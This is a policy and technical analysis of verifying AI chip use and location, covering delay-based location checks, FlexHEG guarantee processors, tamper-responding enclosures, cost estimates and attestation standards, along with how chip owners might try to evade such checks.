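Baker and colleagues label their open problems as hardware, computer science or organisational. Sorting them by the kind of work that could settle them is more useful for deciding when to stop. Most have one part that analysis can settle, one that needs a purpose-built device and one that needs a chipmaker.

| Question | Analysis, or experiments on ordinary hardware | A purpose-built device | A chipmaker's cooperation |
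|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chip match its design? | Comparison software, tested on open chip designs | Equipment fast enough to scan samples | The code and layout of a real AI chip |
| What did the cluster run, according to its software? | Checks tested on deliberately disguised jobs | Little | Startup checks that the owner cannot switch off |
| What did the cluster run, according to its traffic? | Analysis of traffic recorded on an ordinary cluster | Fast, tamper-evident taps | Access to the links between individual chips |
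| How much did it compute? | Power models, tested on purchased chips | Sensors that the owner cannot fool | Little, since inspectors can measure a chip's speed |
| Are the keys safe? | Costs of known defences | Physical attacks on a working sample | Use of the design, and control of signing keys |

Training records and power readings are the best subjects for further research without a prototype. A team with ordinary chips can fake a training record, look for a test that exposes it, and publish both. Each round shows more clearly which fakes can be detected. Research on analyzing network traffic could also make a lot of progress without a prototype.

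Research on paper reaches its limits much sooner for protecting keys. Analysis can show whether a design has left room for its defences. Ansari doubts that the small security blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, at about 40,000 transistors each, could fit both the licence check and protection against power measurement and voltage attacks. He bases this on the space that similar defences take up in smartcards and payment terminals, and a more detailed design could test his argument. To learn whether a skilled attacker could extract the key, someone has to build the block and attack it. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had built either this design or a FlexHEG and tested it against physical attacks. Nor had anyone published how much performance a chip loses when all its data passes through a guarantee processor.

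Research is weakest on questions that only a chipmaker can answer. Academics can write software that compares a chip with its design, but they cannot use it on an Nvidia chip without Nvidia's files. A paper can specify which files an inspector would need and how to keep them confidential, but more papers will not help much unless a company decides to take part.

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with development and pilot programmes, then bringing in the best available attackers, and only then asking companies to manufacture the design. Attackers and chipmakers are both scarce, so this order saves their time for designs that have survived earlier tests.

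Even optimistic forecasts depend on work that goes beyond research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) forecasts that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would involve building and installing special verification hardware, and a data centre that both sides had checked and could use for private computations.

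Even if early analysis does not directly shorten the wait, it could save years by exposing a bad design before tape-out, when flaws are still cheap to fix.

### The case for stopping here

Stopping at research is much cheaper than building a FlexHEG prototype, and it is easy to reverse, since a government that changes its mind has no chips to recall. It also gives nobody a key that could shut down someone else's data centre.

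States would also have other ways to check on each other in the meantime. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could begin with relatively little preparation, because large AI projects involve many people who could expose a violation. The paper describing GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. These methods would work less well against a small, loyal and closely watched team. They could also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a project is doing.

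Even research carries some risk of abuse. Baker and colleagues leave better lie detectors off their list of recommended research because governments could misuse them. They also suggest opening some details of how checks work to outside scrutiny and keeping others confidential, because publishing how a check works helps cheats prepare for it.

The main objection to stopping at research is that untested designs create false confidence. A legislator may read that a mechanism is "technically feasible" and assume it is ready. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore attackers could give a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. The Intel module broken in 2020 had passed certification, which involves far more scrutiny than a design on paper has had. Mistakes in silicon are also expensive to correct. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each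 would cost $120 billion.

This objection is strongest if a mandate is close. If governments treat the research as unfinished, an untested design does little harm. Ansari advises them to fund the research but not to pass laws as if the mechanisms he rates as R&D already existed, because unenforceable rules damage the regulator's credibility. Once a government has chosen a mechanism, though, it needs evidence that only attacks on a working device can provide. For software location checks, which Ansari rates as near-term, analysis is already no longer the main obstacle.

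## Prototypes that run on existing chips: location checks by signal delay

Location checks are the most advanced prototypes in chip governance because they need no new silicon. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already hold a secret key and can sign messages with it. The rest is software, which runs on the chip's host computer and on landmark servers. A working demonstration is therefore much closer to a finished product than a prototype guarantee processor would be. The physics is simple, but it is less clear how the check would perform across thousands of data centres on ordinary internet lines when some of their owners want to cheat.

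### From a signed reply to a distance

An unsigned design outline that builds on the IAPS report describes how a landmark and a chip would communicate:

1. The chip's host computer opens an encrypted connection to a landmark and presents a certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip.
2. The landmark sends a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the host computer passes the signature back.
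4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a message down.
6. Other landmarks nearby do the same, and the system combines their results.

The landmark converts the time into a distance with one formula:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. If a chip's reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. The chip is then at most 500 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, or 750 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Any time the chip spends signing the reply counts as travel time, so signing can make the limit too high but not too low.

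A quick reply shows that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy or the owner may have delayed the reply. For example, IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

For export control, a location check needs to show that a chip is too close to a landmark to be in a forbidden country. In an IAPS example, a message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka. The chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 km. That delay does not prove that the chip is in China, but its owner would have to explain why it replies so much more slowly than a chip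 in Tokyo should.

If the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the check could no longer rule out Shanghai, even if the owner is honest. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem. IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide, with a few each for regions far from restricted countries, such as South America and Western Europe, and one for each major city or subregion in East Asia.

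### How often honest chips would fail

The check is harder near a border, as in South Korea. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Seoul is 38 km from North Korea and 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea. At fibre speed, a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 3.9 milliseconds to rule out China and within 0.38 milliseconds to rule out North Korea. But the typical round trip between Microsoft's two cloud regions in South Korea takes 10 milliseconds, so a landmark in one region could show only that a chip in the other was within 1,000 km, which would not rule out China.

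When IAPS converted real delay measurements to distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, it concluded that honest chips would often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time. More landmarks close to data centres would help. The landmarks could also calibrate the system by timing messages to one another, since the distances between them are known. The outline proposes a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay, drawn so that about 95 percent of the measurements fall below it. Calibration gives tighter estimates because it allows for the detours that internet traffic usually takes, but it gives up the physical guarantee. A chip with an unusually direct connection could appear closer than it is.

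Calibrated methods have done well in tests. Research has located computers in Europe with a median error under 100 km using 80 landmarks, and in the United States with similar precision using 450. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used 169 public internet probes to place a server with Nvidia B200 chips within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and rejected 11 decoy sites. This test is closer to the real task, but it covered only one server and gives little evidence of how the method would perform against an owner who has prepared to deceive it.

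Repeated checks would remove some false alarms. The outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging only chips that repeatedly look suspicious. If each of a million compliant chips had a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day, but only about one chip would fail three days in a row if the failures were independent. Real failures would not be independent, because every chip in a data centre with a roundabout connection would fail every day.

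The LessWrong post suggests comparing the response time of the signed reply with that of an ordinary ping to the same internet address. Congestion slows both, so the difference between them would mostly show whether the signature came from somewhere else. An owner could defeat this by slowing the ordinary ping, but the post suggests comparing that ping with pings to nearby addresses.

### The H100 demonstration and what it had to trust

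Transformer reported a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, with landmarks hosted on Google Cloud Run, which runs programs on Google's servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an H100 prototype as rudimentary, and the CAIS Action Fund cites working prototypes on the same chip. None of these accounts names a builder or gives the measured delays and distances. They are good evidence that the signal exchange works on a widely used chip, but not that its results are accurate or secure. Because the landmarks ran on rented servers, a government could probably start a landmark network without building its own servers.

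A check on the H100 relies on confidential computing, a set of Nvidia features that protect customers' data on shared machines. According to the software engineering magazine ACM Queue, these features build on the chip's root of trust and set up a secure session with the driver, which runs in a protected area of the host processor.

The host processor is a concern because most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange themselves. A host that only relays messages cannot make a distant chip look near, because the random number still has to travel to the chip and back. But if the host could copy the chip's credentials, or use them remotely, it could answer in place of a chip that was somewhere else. The outline therefore calls for security measures to prevent this, and notes that newer designs that place the host and AI chip side by side make them harder to separate.

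*Proof of Cloud* (2025) offers a partial answer for rented machines. It combines a chain of evidence from the processor's protected area with one from a security module that the cloud provider vouches for. The prototype uses Intel processors in Google's cloud. This evidence could reassure a customer who trusts the provider, but it would be much less useful to a regulator who suspects the provider of smuggling.

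Outside experts also struggle to examine the Nvidia features. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how the system works because it is proprietary and very complex.

A location check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a well-equipped laboratory might still extract it.

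Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's results for many random starting values. A landmark would later request the result for a value it had not used before. On 24 rented H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 percent.

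Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but a location check depends on milliseconds. If a cheat made the program run 1 percent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of about 2,900 km by fibre. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and call for repeated attack testing. They also need to show that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after shipping, restarts and temperature changes.

### What an owner could do to cheat

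Advocates often stress that cheaters can only delay a reply. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that a delay would look suspicious because it would widen the area where the chip might be. This argument is sound if the rule requires a fast reply. Without a time limit, an owner near a border could add a small delay and make either country a plausible location. IAPS recommends a hard limit, after which regulators would have to accept that the chip might be in a restricted place.

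IAPS is more cautious than the Heritage Foundation, because a private line can also shorten the delay. Messages on the public internet often take long detours. IAPS traces one from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. A direct private fibre would avoid the detour, so it could defeat a check calibrated to ordinary detours, but not one based on the speed of light in fibre, which is the same in a private line. A radio or laser link could in theory defeat that check too, though IAPS doubts that this would be practical. Basing the check on the speed of light in a vacuum would prevent even this, but more chips that are where they should be would then fail.

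Attackers could also target the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of them shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. The outline proposes an estimation method that stays accurate when some landmarks are compromised, and landmarks that can prove they are running the right software.

A smuggled chip might never respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check works only once a chip is running and connected, so it misses diversion during shipping and storage. They propose that BIS create a registry of chips and their owners. Without one, nobody would know which chips should respond. Firewalls usually block messages from unknown servers, so honest owners would have to change their network settings before the check could work.

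Because of these weaknesses, how useful the check is depends on who is trying to evade it. IAPS expects it to deter companies that fear being caught, and compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled spammers get through. A government that does not care about being caught could probably get around it, but doing so would cost money and might sometimes fail.

### What the check costs

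In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only check would cost less than $1 million. It also estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in fees and maintenance, though it calls these per-server figures extremely tentative. At those rates, setting up 40 servers and running them for three years would cost $300,000 to $900,000.

Avellar and Grunewald's figures are much higher. They allow up to $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit the 2024 IAPS report, although that report gives the lower figures. Their landmark range matches another estimate that Transformer attributes to IAPS, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. The number of servers probably reflects a more ambitious goal. Several dozen might show that chips are not in restricted countries,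 while AI Frontiers cites research that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500.

CSET's view that the cost is "non-trivial" fits the higher range better. Even so, the cost is small compared with the trade in question. At $30,000 per H100, $12.5 million would buy about 420 chips, while the smuggler with the Malaysian shell company bought 2,400. These estimates cover firmware and servers but not the investigators who would follow up suspicious results.

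Avellar and Grunewald compare the delay check with other ways to establish where chips are:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Little | Owners can forge documents |
| Inspecting the site | High | High | Expensive, and owners can stage it |
| Inspecting by remote video | Medium | Moderate, for set-up only | AI could generate a false video |
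| Asking owners to return random chips | High | Moderate | Needs a registry and trained staff abroad |
| Timing signed replies | High | Little | Cannot see chips in transit or switched off |

The ratings are their own judgement, and nobody yet uses delay checks or random returns for export control. Inspections have a longer record, which includes serious failures. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with genuine-looking serial numbers after sending the real servers to China. Replicas have no secret key, so asking each machine for a signed reply would have exposed them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

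### Testing at a global scale

Industry groups object that the method is unproven. In a July 2025 letter to Congress, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any law. According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Action Fund calls this circular, because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. It also says that Nvidia has called software-based location verification technically feasible.

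The critics are right about the evidence. Nvidia's statement addresses whether engineers could build the check, not how often it would wrongly flag honest owners, and the tests described above are too small or too artificial to settle that question. But the Action Fund is right that a law is not the only way to find out. Engineers could install the software on a few chips in each of several hundred data centres whose locations they know, and publish how often the check fails. Because chips in the same building tend to fail the check together, testing many sites would matter more than testing many chips. An independent team could then try to deceive the system.

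The trade associations point out that many data centres are cut off from outside networks, so their chips cannot answer a landmark's signal. The bill before Congress would let such sites use audits or inventories instead.

### What early work on a location check saves

Design, production and replacement take up six of the eight years in the illustrative timetable for tamper-proof chips. A location check that uses existing keys avoids all three and needs only software, landmarks, testing and agreement on who runs the system. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those possible in about a year. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high but allow 2 to 4 years.

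Early work can save at most these totals, which are much shorter than the wait for new chips. A prototype that had already passed a trial at several hundred sites would remove most of the testing. It would also give legislators a measured failure rate on which to base the time limit and the penalties. The chipmaker would still have to issue the firmware, since its chips reject software it has not signed. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, does not expect this to take Nvidia much effort, and the company is already developing a location tool of its own.

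Postponing the landmarks costs little. Running the largest proposed network for a year while waiting for a law would cost $12.5 million and raise the break-even value of a year from the $4 million calculated earlier to $50 million. It makes more sense to finish and test the software early on a few rented servers, and to rent the rest once a law is close.

A software prototype cannot make the key harder to steal. Petrie and colleagues note that a location check needs only reliable proof of the chip's identity, not a complete FlexHEG, but that stronger physical protection for the key would make the check much more trustworthy than it is on current chips. The lack of that protection matters little if a smuggler with no laboratory is reselling a few hundred chips, but a great deal if a government is moving them. Protecting the key against a government requires new hardware.

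## Prototypes that need new hardware: guarantee processors and sealed enclosures

A FlexHEG would supply the physical protection that today's location checks lack, and it would let a chip prove much more than its location. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that this needs new hardware. In theory, software alone could verify some of the same claims with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but these proofs still require far too much computation for the amount of data that AI chips process. The FlexHEG design therefore adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne want the two to work independently, partly so that different parties could make them.

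### What the guarantee processor sees

A guarantee processor placed closer to the AI chip can monitor more of its activity, but it has to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, up to 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. A processor that inspected all the memory traffic would need to be part of the chip package.

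Petrie and Aarne think outside engineers have the best chance with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data has to pass through it, it already contains programmable processors, and Amazon replaces Nvidia's card with its own. The card could not monitor traffic on the faster links between neighbouring chips, but it could read samples directly from the chip's memory. A skilled attacker might fake those readings, because they travel through several components. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing features also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory, so this design would probably need Nvidia's help.

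### Checking a rule and reporting the result

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10^26 operations. The difficulty is that thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange partial results. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

1. Every chip restarts, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor opens a log with a new identifier for that chip and a count of zero.
2. The processor adds each operation that its own chip performs to that count.
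3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving processor copies any entries it lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

The total behind any result is then:

operations used = sum, over every chip in the log, of the highest count recorded for that chip

The separate entries prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would reach 5,000, because A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

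An owner could try to cheat by finishing one run and feeding the result into the next as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or the processor could accept only data above a minimum age. If that minimum were three months, reaching 10^27 operations through ten permitted runs would take more than two years. The method also depends on each processor counting its own chip's operations correctly, which Petrie and Aarne assume it can do.

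To enforce other rules, such as a ban on a particular training technique, the guarantee processor needs a record of which operations the chip performed. The owner's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the processor would repeat a random sample to check the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. If it could recheck one operation in 192, an owner who falsified 500 operations would have about a 93 percent chance of being caught, provided the processor could read the chip's memory reliably.

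Storing these declarations is harder. Each chip might produce 10 kilobytes of them a second, so a cluster of a million chips would produce 10 gigabytes a second, faster than a storage drive can write. The processors would have to summarise the record together, in a way that depends on the rule.

The processor's report can be as short as a signed certificate stating that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, without giving the exact number. The certificate goes to the chip's owner, who can show it to a customer, a regulator or a treaty partner. A government could require the owner to hand it over, but the device would not need to contact anyone. If the processor can't check a claim automatically, the owner could let an inspector study the detailed records in a controlled room.

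The processor could optionally enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them. It could require new rules to be signed by enough of the authorised parties, such as five governments out of seven.

### How the enclosure responds to an attack

For some purposes, the enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. People have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed would be difficult. A seal is therefore useful for proving what the chips did in the past, but much less useful for guaranteeing what they will do, because an owner who has openly abandoned an agreement does not care about a broken seal.

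A tamper-responding enclosure would act before the attacker reached the processor:

1. A fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit inside constantly measures its electrical properties.
2. Drilling or cutting changes the measurement. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, and unusual temperatures or voltages. A battery keeps them running if someone cuts the power.
3. The circuit erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign certificates.
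4. If the owner has agreed to enforcement, the circuit also disables the chip permanently, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The enclosure could also derive its key from tiny irregularities in the mesh, an example of a physically unclonable function. Cutting the mesh would destroy the key even without a battery. But generating the key might take seconds, which is too long to stop some attacks. Losing the key also might not disable the chip. A manufacturer could encrypt the firmware so that the chip needed the key to start, but if one employee leaked an unencrypted copy, attackers could use it on every chip they opened.

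### From the 2024 vision to the 2025 revision

Dalrymple, who developed the original idea, wanted a device that would enforce agreed rules entirely by itself. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, governments would not need a register of chips, location checks or human inspectors, because nobody could bypass the rules without destroying the chip. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, broadened the definition and concluded that important parts of the original vision were probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

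| Question | Original vision | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether work is allowed? | The device, automatically | The device for precise rules, people for the rest |
| Does information leave the device? | No | Some, if the owner shares it or a government requires it |
| What happens after tampering? | The chip stops working permanently | The keys are lost; disabling the chip is optional |
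| Are inspections and a chip register necessary? | No | Probably, for early versions |
| Can the device limit future rules? | Yes | Probably not at first |

The main problem is that a chip cannot detect its owner's intent. Searching software for security flaws is the same computation whether the owner wants to repair them or exploit them. Many safety requirements are also too vague to turn into an automatic test, especially one that has to work while the owner is trying to fool it. When the chip can't determine whether a use is allowed, someone else needs to see at least some evidence about that use.

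The original vision also required people to trust that a new technology was essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues think such trust is unjustifiable until the devices have been widely used, so inspectors would probably have to visit the chips. The inspectors would then need to know where the chips were.

Limiting future rules is also difficult because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language and write a layer of firmware that nobody could ever change. A mistake in that layer would be permanent. Even if the engineering worked, the governments that controlled the rules might not agree to limit their own power, and states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

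The revision makes FlexHEG easier to build but gives up much of what made it distinctive. A device that only verifies claims needs other people to judge them and punish violations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal from Oxford, describes a method that would only collect raw evidence of what a cluster did, leaving others to decide whether the work was allowed.

### Dalrymple's six sub-problems

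In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept's feasibility two months before the revision, Dalrymple (2025) still wanted both permanent limits on future rules and rules that governments could update every ten minutes. He divided the design into six smaller problems, which he said were "still not all completely solved". The last column of the table below adds difficulties from the other FlexHEG papers and from the destruction tests described in the next section.

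| Sub-problem | Dalrymple's proposal | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a break-in | Sensors for heat, force and electrical disturbance around the whole device | The enclosure must still let heat out |
| Preventing leaks | Ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise that hides signals from inside | He argued from basic physics and gave no measurements |
| Disabling the chip | Fuses buried among layers that generate the memory's key | Fuses need a new chip design, and methods for existing chips are less developed |
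| Checking the rules | A separate, isolated processor that approves code before it runs | Intent and safety are hard to define as automatic tests |
| Receiving new rules | Signed broadcasts through a link that carries data only inwards | Limiting future rules needs firmware that nobody can correct |
| Covering a whole cluster | Encrypted links between devices | One compromised device could expose data from others that share keys with it |

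Dalrymple thinks HACMS, a US defence research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that engineers can write software and prove mathematically that it has no exploitable bugs. He is less confident about the hardware, and called security against physical and electromagnetic attacks "less clearly possible".

### What teams have built

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that work had begun on an open-source proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components. It would cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and would not meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, there was a prototype flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) system that used high-resolution power measurements. Power readings can help check how hard a chip is working, but they don't test the more ambitious design, in which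 all data passes through the guarantee processor.

In a job advertisement for TamperSec, which makes enclosures for AI hardware, jonathan h writes that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, but gives no test results. TamperSec and two other teams in this field, Amodo Design and Earendil, do not appear to have published any device tests, overhead measurements or results of attacks by outsiders. They may have private results, and university teams may have made progress that is harder to find. But Ansari found that nobody had tested a FlexHEG against physical attacks as of April 2026, which suggests that the main claim, that these devices can resist such attacks, is still unproven.

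The most detailed public results are for disabling a chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, describes eight attempts to destroy an Nvidia P100, an older GPU, with small explosives. Four attempts destroyed or shattered the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker considered the method suitable for immediate deployment, but safe containment, shipping certification and integration with advanced tamper sensors were still future work. A data centre would have difficulty accepting the method before those problems were solved.

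Sealed devices already protect other kinds of hardware. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest FIPS 140 security rating. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although someone broke an older IBM model. The products are encouraging, but they protect processors that handle cryptographic keys, not AI chips that produce over a kilowatt of heat. Their makers also publish little about how the protection works, but rival governments would need to examine a FlexHEG in detail before trusting it.

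### What a prototype would cost

In 2025, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for a focused research organisation, a team working full-time on one technical goal. The organisation would receive $2 million to $10 million in seed money and aim to produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. Longview called the design "highly ambitious" and expected it to take "many person-years".

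These statements fit together only if more money follows or the first devices are quite limited. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the seed money would pay for 8 to 40 person-years. Petrie and Aarne's four projects add up to more than that:

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Reliable log of calculations | about 24 |
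| Automatic rule checks | 14 or more |
| Total | 52–92 or more |

At the same salary, the total would cost $13 million to $23 million before equipment or chip manufacturing. Finishing in three years would take at least 17 people. A $10 million grant could therefore pay for a good enclosure and a simple guarantee processor, but probably not the whole system. It would also use up the budget of Longview's call, which was to distribute $2 million to $10 million across all its topics.

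The 2024 memo set a target of "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if there was a coordinated effort. Petrie and Aarne then wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but their own estimate of two to four years from the start of a project left little or no room for delay. Without a publicly tested device by late 2026, the 2027 goal looks unachievable.

### Why outsiders need to attack the prototype

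Engineers can't prove mathematically that a sealed enclosure is secure, as they can for some properties of software. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the design of physical defences is a much less established science than cryptography. They expect existing commercial protection to fall short, partly because chipmakers hurry to release products and buyers are poorly equipped to judge security. The best evidence that an enclosure works is that skilled people with good equipment have tried to open it and failed.

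These tests belong at the prototype stage, when designers can still change the device. Longview's call emphasizes flaws that nobody can patch after a chip leaves the factory. It also invites competitions in which outsiders try to break new mechanisms. Outsiders should take part in testing because designers may miss the same weaknesses they missed when designing the device.

A useful test would measure the cost of an attack as well as whether it succeeded. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. If two people needed a week to open each enclosure without leaving a trace, opening 10,000 would take about 400 person-years, which might deter a government that wanted to train a secret model. But if the first success produced a tool that opened the rest in minutes, the enclosures would offer almost no protection.

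How secure an enclosure needs to be also depends on how many chips an attacker must compromise. Aarne and Petrie point out that hiding a large training run would require compromising many chips, but stealing a powerful model might require only one. The same enclosure could therefore be good enough for a treaty on training and inadequate for protecting a model.

Longview doubts that any enclosure could stop a rival state that does not mind being caught, and wants to focus on owners who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. That focus makes tamper evidence the sensible first goal. The same doubt weakens the case for devices that enforce rules against their owners, because a state that openly left an agreement would be the hardest attacker to stop.

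### What a bench device leaves unanswered

A prototype that survives these attacks might still be impractical in a data centre. Nvidia's B200 chip produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler, but it would need openings for air or liquid, which an attacker might use.

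Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but they make maintenance harder. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 97 percent chance of losing at least one in the first year. After four years, about 13 would have failed. The operator would have to buy spare chips in advance or let technicians open the enclosure, which would give attackers an opportunity.

Performance across a rack is also hard to judge from a few devices. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its neighbours would take the equivalent of 3 percent of the chip's computing power, or 11 percent for the traffic to its memory. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead. But some network switches also combine results from many chips as data passes through them, which they couldn't do with encrypted data unless they became secure devices themselves.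 Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a 1 to 2 percent increase in cost ordinarily and 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. Nobody has published measurements that show whether a FlexHEG would meet either limit.

A handful of hand-built devices also cannot show the manufacturing yield, the share of finished units that work. Factories could deliberately make compromised devices, so Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one device in every thousand. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, these inspections would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. For 3,000 devices, the chance would be 95 percent.

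False alarms would be especially expensive in an enclosure that destroys its chip. If enclosures wrongly destroyed 1 percent of their chips each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the annual rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 device-years without a false alarm. That would take 300 years with ten devices on a bench, or one year with 3,000 devices in a working data centre.

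## Agreed standards and open reference designs

Once one team's prototype has survived expert attack, a government may want the same mechanism in chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. The companies would then need a common specification, so that one program can check the reports from all three. They may also want a reference implementation, a published working version of a design that others can inspect, test and copy. Cloud and chip companies have already produced both for the parts of chip governance that overlap with their own security, mainly identifying a chip and checking its startup software, but very little for location, metering or licences.

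### What the parties would have to agree on

Standards are furthest along for the format of attestation messages. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general architecture for attestation that divides the work among three parties. The attester, such as a server with an AI chip, produces signed evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with known good values and issues a result. The relying party, which could be a bank or an export-control office, acts on the result without having to understand the evidence. In April 2025 the IETF added a standard token for carrying attestation claims.

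The token can carry a location, but only as map coordinates. In *Geographic Attestation Results*, Richardson (2026) argues that coordinates reveal more than the relying party needs and don't show whose law applies, which is usually the legal question. For example, South Korea's consulate in Los Angeles is usually treated as Korean for legal purposes, but the street a few metres away is not. His draft has the verifier report a country code instead. It doesn't specify how the verifier determines the location, so the same code could come from a satellite signal, a timed reply or a human inspector.

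Agreeing on keys is harder. Data-centre operators want to add their own identities to the ones chipmakers issue, but SPDM, a protocol that servers use to question their components, had no standard way to do this, so each vendor invented its own. A new specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, provides a standard method. CHIPS Alliance (2026), a group that hosts open hardware projects, expects SPDM 1.5 to include it.

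A regulator would complicate this arrangement. Some security chips let the owner take control of the firmware and install updates without the maker's signature. That suits a cloud company, but the owner could defeat a location check or a meter by replacing the firmware that runs it. A governance standard would have to require someone other than the owner to sign some layers of firmware. Baker and colleagues think the right to approve firmware could pass from the maker to a chosen inspector, but the owner would then have to trust the inspector. If both had to sign, neither could plant harmful code alone, though either could block an urgent security fix.

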